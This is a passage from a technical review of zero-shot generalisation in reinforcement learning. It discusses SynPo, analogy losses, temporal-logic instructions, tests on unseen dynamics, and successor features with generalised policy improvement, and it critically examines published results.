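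SynPo is an older attempt to learn from fewer combinations. In 2018, Hu, Chen and colleagues, in *Synthesized Policies for Transfer and Adaptation across Tasks and Environments*, gave each environment and each task its own learned vector. A small network turns the two vectors into K coefficients, α₁ to α_K. These mix K matrices, Θ₁ to Θ_K, that all environments and tasks share. The score of action a in state s is

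ψ(s)ᵀ (α₁Θ₁ + … + α_KΘ_K) φ(a)

where ψ(s) and φ(a) are lists of features of the state and the action. The higher the score, the more likely the policy is to choose the action. Unlike a separate module, each matrix trains on every pair, and only the proportions change from one pair to the next.

The network could still treat each training pair as a unit and learn nothing reusable. To discourage this, Hu and colleagues added two losses. One trains a classifier to identify the environment from features of the agent's behaviour, using the environment vectors, and the other does the same for the task, using the task vectors. The environment's vector therefore has to carry information about the environment whatever the task, and likewise for the task's vector. SynPo also predicts rewards, using the same matrices with different coefficients.

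The main experiment used 20 mazes and 20 tasks. Each task was to collect two of five coloured treasures in a given order. The agent saw only the nine cells around it and the locations of the treasures. It trained on 144 of the 400 maze–task pairs, mostly by imitating expert demonstrations, and was tested on the other 256.

| Method | Training pairs | Unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| SynPo | 83.3% | 82.1% |
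| Plain network with both embeddings | 69.0% | 66.1% |
| SynPo without the maze embedding | 64.1% | 41.5% |
| Separate module for each maze and task | 50.9% | 30.4% |

SynPo succeeded almost as often on unseen pairs as on seen ones. Further training by reinforcement learning raised its success rate on unseen pairs to 96%. In a smaller experiment with 10 mazes and 10 tasks, Hu and colleagues varied the share of maze-task pairs used in training. Success on unseen pairs rose with that share, but more slowly once it reached 40%.

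The plain network also lost only three points, so most of SynPo's lead on unseen pairs was already there in training. The separate modules lost 20 points, and their results varied widely between random seeds. Each maze module had trained with about seven tasks on average, and the modular agent in CompoSuite had also performed poorly when each module was trained in few combinations.

SynPo's advantage over the version without scene embeddings nearly disappeared in THOR, a simulator of realistic indoor scenes in which the agent has to find and handle objects. On unseen pairs of scene and task, SynPo succeeded 35.4% of the time, the version without scene embeddings 33.3%, and the plain network 25.8%. Perhaps the camera image already gave the agent enough information about the scene. SynPo reached 55.6% on training pairs, so in THOR it did lose about 20 points on new combinations.

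Hu and colleagues also tested mazes and tasks that training had not included. They trained on 10 of each, then added 10 more of each. They learned an embedding for each new maze and task from a few demonstrations while keeping the rest of the network fixed, so these tests are few-shot.

| What is new | SynPo | Plain network |
|---|---|---|
| Only the pair | 82.1% | 66.1% |
| The maze or the task | 50.5% / 21.5% | 13.8% / 20.7% |
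| Both the maze and the task | 13.5% | 6.3% |

The first row comes from the larger experiment, so the drop from it is only approximate. It is also unclear whether a new maze or a new task is harder. Hu and colleagues' table of results gives 50.5% for new mazes with known tasks and 21.5% for new tasks in known mazes, but the caption to their grid of individual results describes transfer to new tasks as easier. For the pairs in the last row, they had learned the embedding of each new maze and task from pairs with a known partner. When they instead learned the embeddings from pairs in which both the maze and the task were new, SynPo's success was 12.9%. Even with demonstrations, SynPo did far worse with new mazes and tasks than with new combinations of known ones.

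### New instructions and longer ones

An instruction can be new because it pairs a familiar verb with a familiar object for the first time, or because it lists more familiar steps than the instructions used in training. *Zero-Shot Task Generalization with Multi-Task Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Singh and colleagues, 2017) tested both cases in a three-dimensional world based on the game Minecraft. The results of this early study are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how much a designer can gain by giving the network information about how tasks are related.

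The agent had to visit, pick up or transform objects such as pigs and sheep. Training covered only some of the verb–object pairs. Oh and colleagues added a loss that makes the embeddings follow analogies. If e(visit, pig) is the embedding of "visit the pig", the loss pushes

e(visit, pig) − e(visit, sheep) ≈ e(pick up, pig) − e(pick up, sheep)

Two further terms in the loss keep the embeddings of different tasks apart. Without them, the network could satisfy every analogy by giving all tasks the same embedding. Adding the analogy loss raised success on unseen pairs from 34.8% to 99.5%. Success on training pairs was 99.8% with or without it, so the difference appeared only on unseen pairs.

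The loss needs only the names of the tasks, not episodes, so it can put an unseen pair in the right place in the embedding space without the agent ever attempting it. But the designer has to know which analogies hold. In another version, the instruction "interact with" meant picking up some kinds of object and transforming others, and the test used kinds that had never occurred with this instruction in training. The success rate was 2.2% without the loss and 99.7% with it. An agent could not have guessed which of the two groups a new kind of object belonged to, but the analogies supplied that information because Oh and colleagues allowed them only within a group.

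For longer instructions, a trained controller reads a list of instructions, keeps track of its place and chooses which skill to use next. It was trained on lists of four instructions and completed 95% of them. It completed 75% of lists of 20 familiar instructions and 56% of lists of 20 that included unseen ones. A list of 20 is equivalent to five lists of four, and 0.95⁵ is about 77%, so the ordinary accumulation of errors would account for most of the drop from 95% to 75%. A controller that could switch skills only after the current one had finished never completed a list of 20.

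More recent work has studied how training should build up to larger sets of instructions. *Human-like compositional learning of visually-grounded concepts using synthetic environments* (2025) reports that agents following instructions built around determiners or prepositions succeeded on at least 76% of held-out combinations. An agent trained first on prepositions alone, beginning with a smaller set, needed only 100,000 further episodes on a much larger set of instructions that combined prepositions with determiners. Agents that started directly on the larger preposition environment, with 4,800 instructions, had not converged after 3.5 million episodes.

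### Instructions in temporal logic

Ordinary sentences can be ambiguous about order and about what to avoid. *Linear temporal logic* states both precisely. Its building blocks are propositions, such as "the agent is on a square that the queen attacks", which are true or false at each moment. The formula

F(queen ∧ (¬knight U rook))

means that the agent must eventually (F) reach a square attacked by the queen, and from then on avoid squares attacked by the knight until (U) it reaches one attacked by the rook. The symbols ∧ and ¬ stand for "and" and "not". Since formulas can contain other formulas, there is no limit to the number of tasks.

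In *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, Giuri, Jackermeier and Abate (2025) first convert the formula automatically into an automaton, a diagram of stages that tracks the agent's progress. A path through the diagram that satisfies the formula gives a sequence of steps. Each step has two short Boolean formulas, one for what must become true and one for what must not happen before then. In the example, the first step is to reach "queen", and the second is to reach "rook" while avoiding "knight".

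A graph neural network turns each Boolean formula into a vector, and a recurrent network combines the vectors into a task embedding. If several paths would satisfy the formula, the agent takes the one it estimates will yield the most future reward. Whenever the stage changes, it computes a new path and a new embedding.

In the test environment, ChessWorld, the agent moves like a king on a chessboard with five black pieces, and several pieces may attack the same square. An earlier method, DeepLTL, represents a goal as a list of all the sets of propositions that would satisfy it. In ChessWorld, the goal of reaching a square attacked by the queen requires five sets: queen alone, queen and rook, queen and bishop, and two sets of three. As a Boolean formula, the same goal is just "queen". Giuri and colleagues expect formulas to help with new combinations, because a policy that has learned what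 "a", "b" and "and" mean can work out "a and b".

The new method and DeepLTL were tested on seven groups of tasks that end after a finite number of steps. The largest difference was on tasks in which the agent had to avoid three pieces on the way to a square attacked by two. The new method succeeded in 82.6% of attempts and DeepLTL in 68.8%. When the agent had to avoid all five pieces first, the success rates were 74.3% and 67.1%. In the other five groups, the methods were within three percentage points of each other, and both succeeded more than 90% of the time.

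The gap looked much wider on some tasks that never end, such as reaching a square attacked by the queen and staying on such squares forever. In one group of these tasks, the new method averaged 86.0% success over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 28 points, and DeepLTL averaged 40.0%, with a standard deviation of 49 points. These figures would result if DeepLTL succeeded every time in two runs and never in the other three, while the new method succeeded every time in four runs and 30% of the time in the fifth. If that is what happened, the gap reflects how often training worked more than how well a trained policy generalised.

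Training already included conjunctions such as "bishop and queen", conditions with several pieces to avoid, and tasks that required staying on certain squares. The test formulas were therefore mostly new combinations of familiar kinds of parts, and a high score doesn't show that the policy could handle a conjunction that was absent from its training. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) describes more graded tests for the same kind of policy. They vary the length of the sequence, the number of propositions and the complexity of the environment, and add formulas with more things to avoid. Changing these one at a time makes it easier to identify which one causes failures.

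### More objects than in training

A test task can also contain more copies of a familiar part than the training tasks did. In *Policy Architectures for Compositional Generalization in Control*, Zhou, Kumar and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated robot to push three cubes to their targets, or to set three switches, and then tested it with one to six cubes or switches. Tests with four or more extrapolate in the number of objects, even though each object is familiar.

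A plain network is badly suited to it. It has a fixed number of inputs, so the designer must reserve places for six cubes and fill three of them with zeros during training. The weights on those places never learn anything, as with a one-hot code for a new task. Zhou and colleagues instead used networks that apply the same function to every object. In the simpler design, called Deep Sets, the action is

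ρ(φ(u, e₁, g₁) + … + φ(u, e_N, g_N))

where u is the state of the robot, eᵢ the state of object i and gᵢ its goal. The functions φ and ρ are small networks. The sum can have any number of terms, and the order of the objects makes no difference. Zhou and colleagues prove that the best policy in such tasks doesn't depend on the order either. Their other design uses self-attention, which lets the network compare objects with one another before it adds up the results.

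The plain network learned the training task only for the switches, and it failed completely with more than three of them. The other two designs still worked with more objects than in training. In most tests, they matched or beat a hand-built system that handled one object at a time using separately trained skills, and they did considerably better than it with six switches. Tests with fewer parts than in training can also be hard. The self-attention policy did poorly with a single object, probably because it had come to rely on comparisons between objects.

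Zhou and colleagues also tested combinations of skills. Each policy learned to push two cubes to their targets and, in separate episodes, to stack one cube on another. In the test, it had to push one cube into place and then stack the other on top. The self-attention policy succeeded in 60% of attempts and the plain network in 5%. The plain network had succeeded at each training task more than 35% of the time. If the two skills had worked independently, it would have completed both in roughly 12% of attempts, so it had trouble combining the skills as well as performing each one.

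Learning a skill in isolation may not prepare a policy to start from the state that the previous skill produces. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found a similar pattern in language models.

In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, language models trained on single operations, such as one change to a list of numbers, often improved at those operations but did not reliably improve at sequences of them. Models trained on sequences improved greatly at sequences and mostly kept or improved their performance on single operations.

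Large robot policies have the same difficulty with new combinations of learned skills, according to *Same Scene, Different Task*. Some of the remedies it lists are applied at test time, such as interpolating between the text representations of two known tasks. Another generates attempts at the new combinations and adds the successful ones to the training data. Success on those combinations is then no longer zero-shot, though the robot may well be more useful.

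## Tests on unseen dynamics

A heating controller trained in a residential building may later have to keep an office at the same 22 °C. Its goal is unchanged, but the same burst of heat now affects the temperature differently. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses an example like this to define *dynamics generalisation*, in which only the rule that determines the next state differs between training and test.

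### Why new dynamics are hard

Suppose the block-pushing robot from the earlier example applies a force of 2, which is right for a mass of 2 and a target acceleration of 1. If the mass is actually 2.5, the block accelerates at only 0.8. If the robot pushes for a time t without correcting itself, the block's speed falls short by 0.2t and its position by 0.1t². Pushing for ten times as long makes the position error a hundred times as large. A policy that observes the block's position and speed can react to the error, but it also scales its corrections to the wrong mass, and by then the block may be in a state that training never covered.

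A single state may also not reveal the hidden parameter behind the dynamics. For example, a block's position and speed do not show its mass. Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) study this case in *Fast Adaptation to New Environments via Policy-Dynamics Value Functions*.

In other tasks the state does reveal it. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, describe a grid world where a hidden wind pushes the agent towards one wall. After a few steps, the agent's position is itself evidence of the wind's direction. To measure what remains hidden, they compare two predictors of the next state, one that knows the hidden parameter θ and one that knows only the current state s and action a. Their *predictive headroom* is

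mean of KL(T(·|s, a, θ), T̄(·|s, a))

where T is the true distribution of the next state and T̄ is its average over the values of θ that are still plausible given s and a.

The headroom would be 0.871 if every wind were equally likely at every interior position. In 5,000 episodes of random actions it was only 0.077, mostly because the agent's position already carried information about the wind. When Smirnov and colleagues moved the agent to a random position every two steps, the headroom rose to 0.723. The headroom was also low in another environment, where actions failed at random, because the hidden parameter made little difference to the next state.

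A benchmark can therefore randomise the physics even though a policy needs to infer almost nothing about them. These figures come from random actions and one-step predictions, so they may not hold for a trained policy, which would visit different states.

### Six control tasks in three versions

In 2018, Packer and colleagues introduced an early standard protocol for testing policies on unseen dynamics. It uses six simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), pushing a car up a hill (MountainCar), swinging up a two-link pendulum (Acrobot), holding a pendulum upright (Pendulum), and walking with a two-legged robot (HalfCheetah) or a one-legged robot (Hopper). Two or three physical parameters vary in each task, while the goal stays the same.

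Every task has three versions. The default version fixes the parameters. The random version draws them from a range around the default at the start of each episode, and the extreme version draws them from bands on either side of that range. For HalfCheetah, friction is 0.8 in the default version, between 0.5 and 1.1 in the random version, and either between 0.2 and 0.5 or between 1.1 and 1.4 in the extreme version.

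Packer and colleagues trained on each version and tested on all of them, which gives nine training-test pairs. Training lasted 15,000 episodes and testing 1,000. They ran the whole experiment five times. They tuned settings such as the learning rate only on the version used for training, so the test versions could not influence the choice.

They measure the success rate, the share of episodes in which the agent reaches a fixed goal, such as walking 20 metres. A heavier torso changes how much energy the robot uses, and therefore its reward, but it doesn't change the goal. This makes success rates easier to compare than returns across different physics, though some settings are still harder than others.

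Three scores summarise five of the nine pairs. "Default" is the success rate when training and testing on the default version, and "interpolation" is the same for the random version. "Extrapolation" is the geometric mean of three success rates: default to random, default to extreme, and random to extreme. The table gives percentages averaged over the six tasks, except in the last row.

| Algorithm | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
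|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| PPO | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85.4 | 85.2 | 59.3 |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2.5 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| RL² with A2C | 45.8 | 46.3 | 33.5 |
| RL² with PPO | 22.2 | 29.9 | 21.4 |
| PPO, Hopper only | 85.5 | 39.7 | 10.4 |

A2C and PPO are standard algorithms, which here received no information about the physics. EPOpt is a method for training robust policies. After an initial phase, it learns only from the worst tenth of episodes. RL², the recurrent meta-learner introduced earlier, had to adapt to each setting from experience.

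### What the extrapolation score hides

PPO's decline from 78.2 to 70.6 to 48.4 does not by itself show that performance falls as test settings move further from the training settings, because the extrapolation score combines the effects of narrow training and distant testing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy trained on the default version succeeds 50% of the time on the random version and 10% on the extreme one, while a policy trained on the random version succeeds 80% of the time on the extreme one. The extrapolation score, which is the geometric mean of these three rates, is then 34%, even though the policy with varied training did well.

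The low rates after narrow training are also partly by design, because Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that a policy trained on the default version would struggle on the random version and fail on the extreme one.

A geometric mean is also zero if any of its parts is zero. PPO never succeeded on the default version of Pendulum, and its extrapolation score there was 0, although it interpolated with 31.8% success. Without Pendulum, the average extrapolation scores of PPO and A2C are 58.0 and 58.4, so the 15-point gap between them in the table comes from that one task.

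On MountainCar, PPO scored higher on extrapolation (90.2) than on interpolation (84.1), the reverse of the usual order. Packer and colleagues suspected that the extreme version contained many easy settings, in which a strong push moves a light car, and a map of the rewards supported this. A test outside the training range can therefore be easier than one inside it.

On Hopper, performance drops steeply even from default to interpolation, although the interpolation score includes no narrowly trained policies. PPO fell from 85.5% to 39.7% when it was both trained and tested under varied physics. It failed to master the training range, so Hopper's extrapolation score is weak evidence of how well policies extrapolate.

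### EPOpt and RL² in the same tests

EPOpt helped PPO on the three tasks with continuous actions (Pendulum, HalfCheetah and Hopper). On Hopper it doubled the interpolation score to 80.8 and the extrapolation score to 21.4. It did not help overall on the other three tasks, and with A2C it mostly failed to train.

RL² did badly even though Packer and colleagues scored it on the second of two episodes with the same physics, after a full episode of experience, which makes this a few-shot test. Part of the problem was the recurrent network, since PPO with a similar network but without RL² scored only 26.5, 41.0 and 21.6. But A2C did well with that network, scoring 81.3, 72.2 and 60.8, and adding RL² made it much worse. Longer trials did not help on average, as the interpolation score of RL² with A2C fell from 65.2 with one episode per trial to 46.3 with two and 41.1 with five.

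They concluded that the standard algorithms generalised better than the specialised ones. The results for EPOpt with PPO are an exception. The poor results for RL² are mainly evidence that it was hard to train, and don't show that inferring the dynamics is a bad idea.

### Policies that receive the physical parameters

The simplest way to deal with hidden dynamics is to give the agent their parameters. HyperZero, the hypernetwork mentioned earlier, takes a task's parameters and generates the weights of a policy for it. In *Hypernetworks for Zero-shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Rezaei-Shoshtari, Morissette and colleagues (2022) first trained a separate agent on each task for a million steps and recorded ten episodes from each agent. They then trained the hypernetwork to generate policies that reproduce the recorded actions. The hypernetwork also generates a network that estimates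 returns, and an extra loss keeps this network consistent with the policy.

HyperZero, which generates a policy's weights from the task parameters, was tested on a half-cheetah, a walker and a robot finger. The tests changed the reward (the target speed), the dynamics (the length of a body part, which also changes its mass) or both. HyperZero beat every baseline in all three kinds of test, and in many cases came close to an agent trained on the test task itself. One baseline received the same parameters and learned from the same data with the same losses, but its policy took the task embedding as an ordinary input, so HyperZero's advantage over it comes from generating the weights.

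The tests were fairly easy, though. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues randomly assigned 85% of the tasks to training and 15% to testing. The cheetah's torso had 41 possible lengths, from 0.3 to 0.7 in steps of 0.01, so a held-out length was usually only 0.01 from a training length. In about a quarter of such splits, the shortest or longest torso would be among the test tasks, and even then it would usually be only one step outside the training range. The results are strictly zero-shot, but they are evidence about interpolation.

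The same kind of policy can fail outside its training settings if it was trained on only a few. In one environment from *Dynamic Context Scheduling* (2026), a policy that received the context as input was trained on three fixed contexts. It scored 114 on contexts from the training distribution, −10 on contexts below it and −48 on contexts above it. With only three training values, a network may use the context value as little more than a label, much like a one-hot code.

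A description in words can replace the numbers. In the grid world *BabyAI++* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2020), the colour of a floor tile determines its effect. One colour may be a trap, for example, and another may reverse the agent's movements. The pairing of colour and effect changes between episodes, and sentences explain the current one. Training omits some pairings but the test allows all of them, so the test mixes new pairings with familiar ones.

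On an easy level, an agent that matched each sentence to the right tiles succeeded in 97.5% of training episodes and 94.2% of test episodes. An agent that received no description scored 95.8% and 93.7%, so the level hardly required knowledge of the tiles. A third agent, which used the sentences to rescale its visual features, had the best training score (98.6%) and the worst test score (85.5%). Cao and colleagues suspect that it memorised whole sentences instead of learning what the words meant.

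### Policies that infer the dynamics

On a real robot, the friction or wind may be unknown, so the policy has to infer them from the effects of its actions. Raileanu and colleagues designed Policy-Dynamics Value Functions for this purpose. They train a set of policies, each in one environment, and save copies from different stages of training. Running these copies in all the training environments yields examples of good and bad behaviour under each kind of physics.

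One encoder turns a few transitions into a dynamics vector z_d, which must help another network predict the next state. A second encoder turns an episode's states and actions into a policy vector z_π, from which a decoder can reproduce the policy. Finally, a network learns to predict the return of any policy under any dynamics from the starting state s₀:

predicted return = z_πᵀ A(s₀, z_d) z_π

The network computes the matrix A from s₀ and z_d. The unit vector that maximises this expression is the leading singular vector of A, so finding the best policy takes one standard calculation and no trial episodes.

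At test time, an existing policy acts for at most four steps, the encoder computes z_d, and the selected policy controls the rest of the episode. These first steps count towards the score, so the test is zero-shot in the looser sense that allows memory.

Raileanu and colleagues tested it on a spaceship deflected by electric charges, a swimmer in a current, and a four-legged robot in a wind. An angle sets the dynamics in each environment. They trained on 15 directions from 18° to 270° and held out five from 288° to 360°. This leaves a 108° gap between training directions, and the middle held-out direction is 54° from the nearest training direction on either side. Each test angle therefore lies between training angles. Almost every test value of the wind's x and y components also occurred in training, but never a positive x with a negative y. By the definitions used here, this is closer to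 an unseen-combination test than to extrapolation.

A fourth test did go outside the training range. All training robots had medium-length upper legs and short, medium or long ankles, while the test robots had short or long upper legs.

The method did better than the alternatives on most test environments. On the spaceship and the swimmer, it did about as well as policies trained directly on the test environment. The alternatives included a single policy without information about the dynamics, a single policy that received z_d as an input, and RL². They did reasonably well on the training environments but much worse on the new ones. The policy that received z_d had the same information about the dynamics as the method, so identifying the dynamics was not enough to produce the right behaviour.

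### Behavioural foundation models under new dynamics

A *behavioural foundation model* learns from recorded behaviour without rewards, so that it can supply a policy for a reward specified later. Under the definition in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), such methods deal only with new rewards. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, by Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues, extends one such model, based on forward-backward representations, to handle changes in dynamics.

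The original model averages over all the dynamics in its data. In mazes with different walls, it can learn a route based on an average of several layouts that works in none of them. Belief-FB adds an encoder that reads one trajectory of random exploration in the new environment and produces a dynamics vector. Rotation-FB also separates the policies for different dynamics by sampling each policy vector close to the dynamics vector. The paper calls these results zero-shot, but they are few-shot in this report's terminology because the exploration happens before the test episode.

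The next table shows scores on training and test dynamics. The last column shows scores for a robot-manipulation environment. "Environment number" is a version of the model that receives a one-hot code for each training environment.

| Method | Rooms: train / test | Maze: train / test | Wind: train / test | Friction: train / test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.25 / 0.15 | 0.20 / 0.10 | 390 / 250 | 0.40 / 0.20 |
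| Environment number | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.92 / 0.08 | 780 / 50 | 0.95 / 0.00 |
| Belief-FB | 0.70 / 0.40 | 0.76 / 0.45 | 680 / 550 | 0.60 / 0.45 |
| Rotation-FB | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.55 | 740 / 640 | 0.70 / 0.55 |

The version with the environment number is the best in training and the worst in nearly every test.

The friction column shows the clearest case of extrapolation. Training used friction between 0.4 and 1.0, and the test used 0.1 to 0.3. Rotation-FB lost about a fifth of its score, while the original model lost half. The rooms and mazes have random layouts, so it is hard to say how much the 20 test layouts in each differ from the training ones.

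Bobrin and colleagues trained on wind directions from three quarters of the circle and tested on the remaining quarter. Rotation-FB's score fell from 740 on the training winds to 640 on the test winds, but the test winds may have been easier. An agent acting at random scored −190 on the training winds and 250 on the test winds. These averages are noisy, but they suggest that the test winds helped push the robot forward. The original model's test score of 250 is therefore no better than chance, and Rotation-FB's decline may understate how much performance it lost on unseen winds.

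The encoder needs more experience when the effects of the dynamics take longer to observe. Four steps were enough in Raileanu and colleagues' experiments, where a wind or current constantly acts on the body. In the rooms and mazes, Belief-FB did poorly with trajectories shorter than 100 steps, because an agent that observes only its own coordinates learns about a wall by bumping into it.

### World models that read examples

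Inferring the dynamics from examples can also improve a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next and that an agent can use to plan. *Scaling to Adapt* (2026) trained a world model on grid worlds that each had one special mechanism, then tested it on grid worlds that combined two. The model predicted 31.6% of outcomes correctly without examples from the new environment, and 69.3% when given 256 examples with no change to its weights. In a continuous environment with two unseen force settings, accuracy rose only from 11.7% to 32.9%.

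For a new rule in which a gate blocks horizontal movement, examples improved the model's average accuracy but lowered its accuracy in the cases where the gate should have blocked the agent. The model often predicted that the agent would pass through, so a planner that relied on these predictions would keep choosing routes through a closed gate.

### One policy for all dynamics

A robust policy acts without receiving the parameters or inferring them. It is usually trained with *domain randomisation*, which Hamed and colleagues describe as shaping the training distribution by varying physical parameters. EPOpt is a more risk-averse form of this method.

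This approach works when one way of acting suits all the dynamics. Packer and colleagues noticed that half-cheetahs trained on varied physics leaned forward and took shorter, stiffer steps. They moved more slowly but seemed less likely to fall when the physics was unfavourable. The approach cannot work well when different dynamics require different actions in the same state, as in the earlier example of a hidden context.

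Still, a policy without the context can beat one that receives it. In a second environment from *Dynamic Context Scheduling*, the policy that received fixed training contexts scored 313 on contexts below the training distribution. A policy that received no context but trained while the physics changed during each episode scored 456. The varied training may matter more here than the missing context, because the policy that received the context under the same changing physics also scored above 313.

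None of these experiments compares all three approaches on the same out-of-range test. Their results are also hard to combine because the held-out dynamics differ greatly in how far they are from the training dynamics, as the table below shows.

| Test | Training dynamics | Test dynamics | Inside the training range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperZero, cheetah | Random 85% of 41 torso lengths | The other 15% | Nearly always |
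| Policy-Dynamics Value Functions, directions | 18° to 270° | 288° to 360° | In a wide gap between training angles |
| Policy-Dynamics Value Functions, legs | Medium upper legs | Short or long upper legs | No |
| Rotation-FB, friction | 0.4 to 1.0 | 0.1 to 0.3 | No |
| BabyAI++ | Some colour–effect pairs missing | All pairs | Known parts, some new pairs |

### How much of the 2018 pattern remains

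Policies still perform worse outside their training range. Every method in Bobrin and colleagues' friction test scored lower on the unseen values, and *Dynamic Context Scheduling* found that performance collapsed after training on three contexts. World models are affected too. According to *Before We Adapt* (2026), earlier work tried giving Dreamer, a well-known world-model agent, the context as input because its zero-shot generalisation was weak.

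The advantage of plain algorithms over adaptive ones has not held up as well. RL² could learn only from rewards that information about the physics was useful. The encoders in Policy-Dynamics Value Functions and Belief-FB learn directly from predicting the next state, and both methods beat their non-adaptive counterparts on unseen dynamics. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) similarly argues that the internal representations of recurrent agents are typically not grounded in the dynamics. Its method combines inference with generated weights by training a context encoder with a dynamics model and feeding the encoder's output to a hypernetwork. But most of this progress comes from small simulated tasks in which one or two physical properties change.

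### Changing dynamics and reward together

Changing both at once could cost more than the two changes separately. A fair test needs the policy's regret, its shortfall from the best achievable return, in four cases. The extra cost of the combination is

regret(both) − regret(dynamics only) − regret(reward only) + regret(neither)

This number can be positive, as in the block example, where the mass is part of the dynamics and the target acceleration is part of the reward. The rule force = m + a − 1 is exact when either the mass or the acceleration alone rises from 1 to 2, but it is off by 1 when both do. The number is therefore 1, and testing each change separately would have revealed no error. The number can also be negative. If a heavier body already makes a walker fall at once, a higher target speed can hardly make its performance worse.

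The published experiments do not show which case is more common. HyperZero did well on joint changes, but it tested them on different tasks from the separate changes. For the cheetah, the joint grid had only forward speeds, in steps of 1 instead of 0.5, and torso lengths in steps of 0.05 instead of 0.01. The joint test also held out only 15% of the combinations, so nearly every held-out pair had close neighbours in training.

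One level of BabyAI++ changes both the target object and the effects of the tiles from episode to episode. The best agent succeeded in 76.1% of training episodes and 73.2% of test episodes, a small drop. Only the pairings of tile colour and effect were new in the test, so the result doesn't show how much a new reward would lower the success rate.

*Robust Successor Features* (2026) comes closer, training on all four combinations of two transition settings and two reward settings. At test time, the agent received the true transition and reward parameters. Training with varied dynamics and rewards produced the most accurate policies. Varying only the dynamics came second, ahead of varying only the rewards, even though it gave less accurate estimates of returns. A policy can choose the right action despite large errors in its estimates, as long as the best action gets the highest estimate. The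 comparison shows that training should vary both factors, but it does not separate the performance lost when both change from the performance lost when only one does. HyperZero's grid of speeds and torso lengths could measure the loss from changing both if training left out a whole block of long torsos and high speeds instead of scattered pairs.

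## Tests on unseen rewards

When only the reward changes, everything an agent has recorded about its environment stays true. If a walker trained at target speeds of 2 and 3 metres per second is given a target of 5, the same movements will still make it fall over. The agent only lacks a policy for the new reward. A network can supply one by interpolating between the rewards used in training. Alternatively, the agent can recalculate how well its old policies would do under the new reward. That calculation can be exact however far the new reward is from the training rewards, but it can only evaluate behaviour the agent already has.

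### Networks that take the goal as input

A *value function* V(s) gives the return an agent can expect from state s. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) added the goal g as a second input, so one network V(s, g) estimates the best achievable return from any state for any goal. A version that also takes an action, Q(s, a, g), gives the agent a policy for a goal it never trained on, which is to pick the action with the highest value. The accuracy of those values depends on how the network interpolates.

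Their best design maps the state to one vector and the goal to another, then takes the dot product of the two. To train it, they filled a table with values, one row per state and one column per goal, and found a low-rank approximation to the table, which gave a vector for each state and each goal. They then trained one network to produce the state vectors and another to produce the goal vectors. Jung and co-workers later relied on a similar low-rank assumption for their robot policies.

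Schaul and colleagues tested interpolation and extrapolation separately in small grid worlds, where they could calculate the true values and give them to the network. In the interpolation test, a random half of the positions in a room were training goals and the other half were test goals, and the policies performed usefully well on the test goals. In the extrapolation test, the training goals were in three rooms of a maze and the test goals were in the fourth. The policies scored about 24%, where 0% is random behaviour and 100% is optimal. Sharing features between the state and goal networks helped them reach even this score, as did including states from the fourth room in training, though never as goals.

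### Successor features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replace part of this interpolation with arithmetic. They assume that the reward at each step t is a weighted sum of features:

rₜ = φₜ · w

The list φₜ describes what happened in that step, such as which kind of object the agent picked up. The weights w set how much each feature counts toward the reward, and only the weights differ between tasks.

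Suppose the agent takes action a in state s and then follows a fixed policy π. Its expected return is

Q(s, a) = E[φ₀·w + γφ₁·w + γ²φ₂·w + …]

Since w is the same at every step, it can move outside the sum:

Q(s, a) = E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …] · w = ψ(s, a) · w

The vector ψ(s, a) contains the *successor features* of π, the expected discounted total of each feature under that policy. They depend on the dynamics and the policy, but not on the weights. An agent can learn them with any standard reinforcement-learning method by treating each feature as a reward. Evaluating π on a new task then requires only the dot product of ψ(s, a) and the task's weights.

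This evaluation has no training range. If ψ is exact, the result is also exact for weights a thousand times larger than those in training, or for weights of the opposite sign. (A change in the dynamics, by contrast, would change ψ itself.)

### Choosing between old policies

An agent with several old policies can combine them by *generalised policy improvement*. In each state, it calculates the value of every action under every old policy, using the new weights, and takes the action with the highest value of all:

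π(s) = the action a that maximises maxᵢ ψᵢ(s, a) · w

Barreto and co-workers prove that, with exact successor features, the resulting policy does at least as well as every old policy from every state. If the estimated values are off by up to ε, it may fall short of the best old policy by up to 2ε/(1 − γ).

It can also beat all of them. Suppose an agent collects apples and pears, with a discount factor of 0.9. If it goes left, it picks an apple and the episode ends. If it goes right, it picks a pear and reaches a second tree, where it can pick either an apple or a pear before the episode ends. It has trained on two tasks, one that rewards only apples, with weights (1, 0), and one that rewards only pears, with weights (0, 1). The apple policy goes left, since an apple is worth 1 now and only 0.9 one step later. If it reached the second tree, it would pick the apple. The pear policy goes right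 and picks a second pear.

In the new task, an apple is worth 1 and a pear 0.5:

| First action | Policy followed afterwards | Successor features (apples, pears) | Value with weights (1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Apple | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Right | Apple | (0.9, 1) | 1.4 |
| Left | Pear | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Right | Pear | (0, 1.9) | 0.95 |

The agent goes right and takes the apple at the second tree. This earns 1.4, the best possible return, while the apple policy alone would earn 1 and the pear policy 0.95. Neither training task required a pear followed by an apple.

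### How far the guarantee reaches

A further theorem by Barreto and colleagues compares the new policy with the best possible one:

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × distance + ε)

Here φ_max is the greatest length of a feature vector, and the distance is from the new weights to the nearest training weights. As with the continuity bounds for interpolation, the permitted loss grows with this distance.

In the fruit example, φ_max is 1 and the nearest training weights, (1, 0), are 0.5 away, so the bound allows a loss of up to 20 × 0.5 = 10. The actual loss is 0, and even the worst policy would lose only 0.45.

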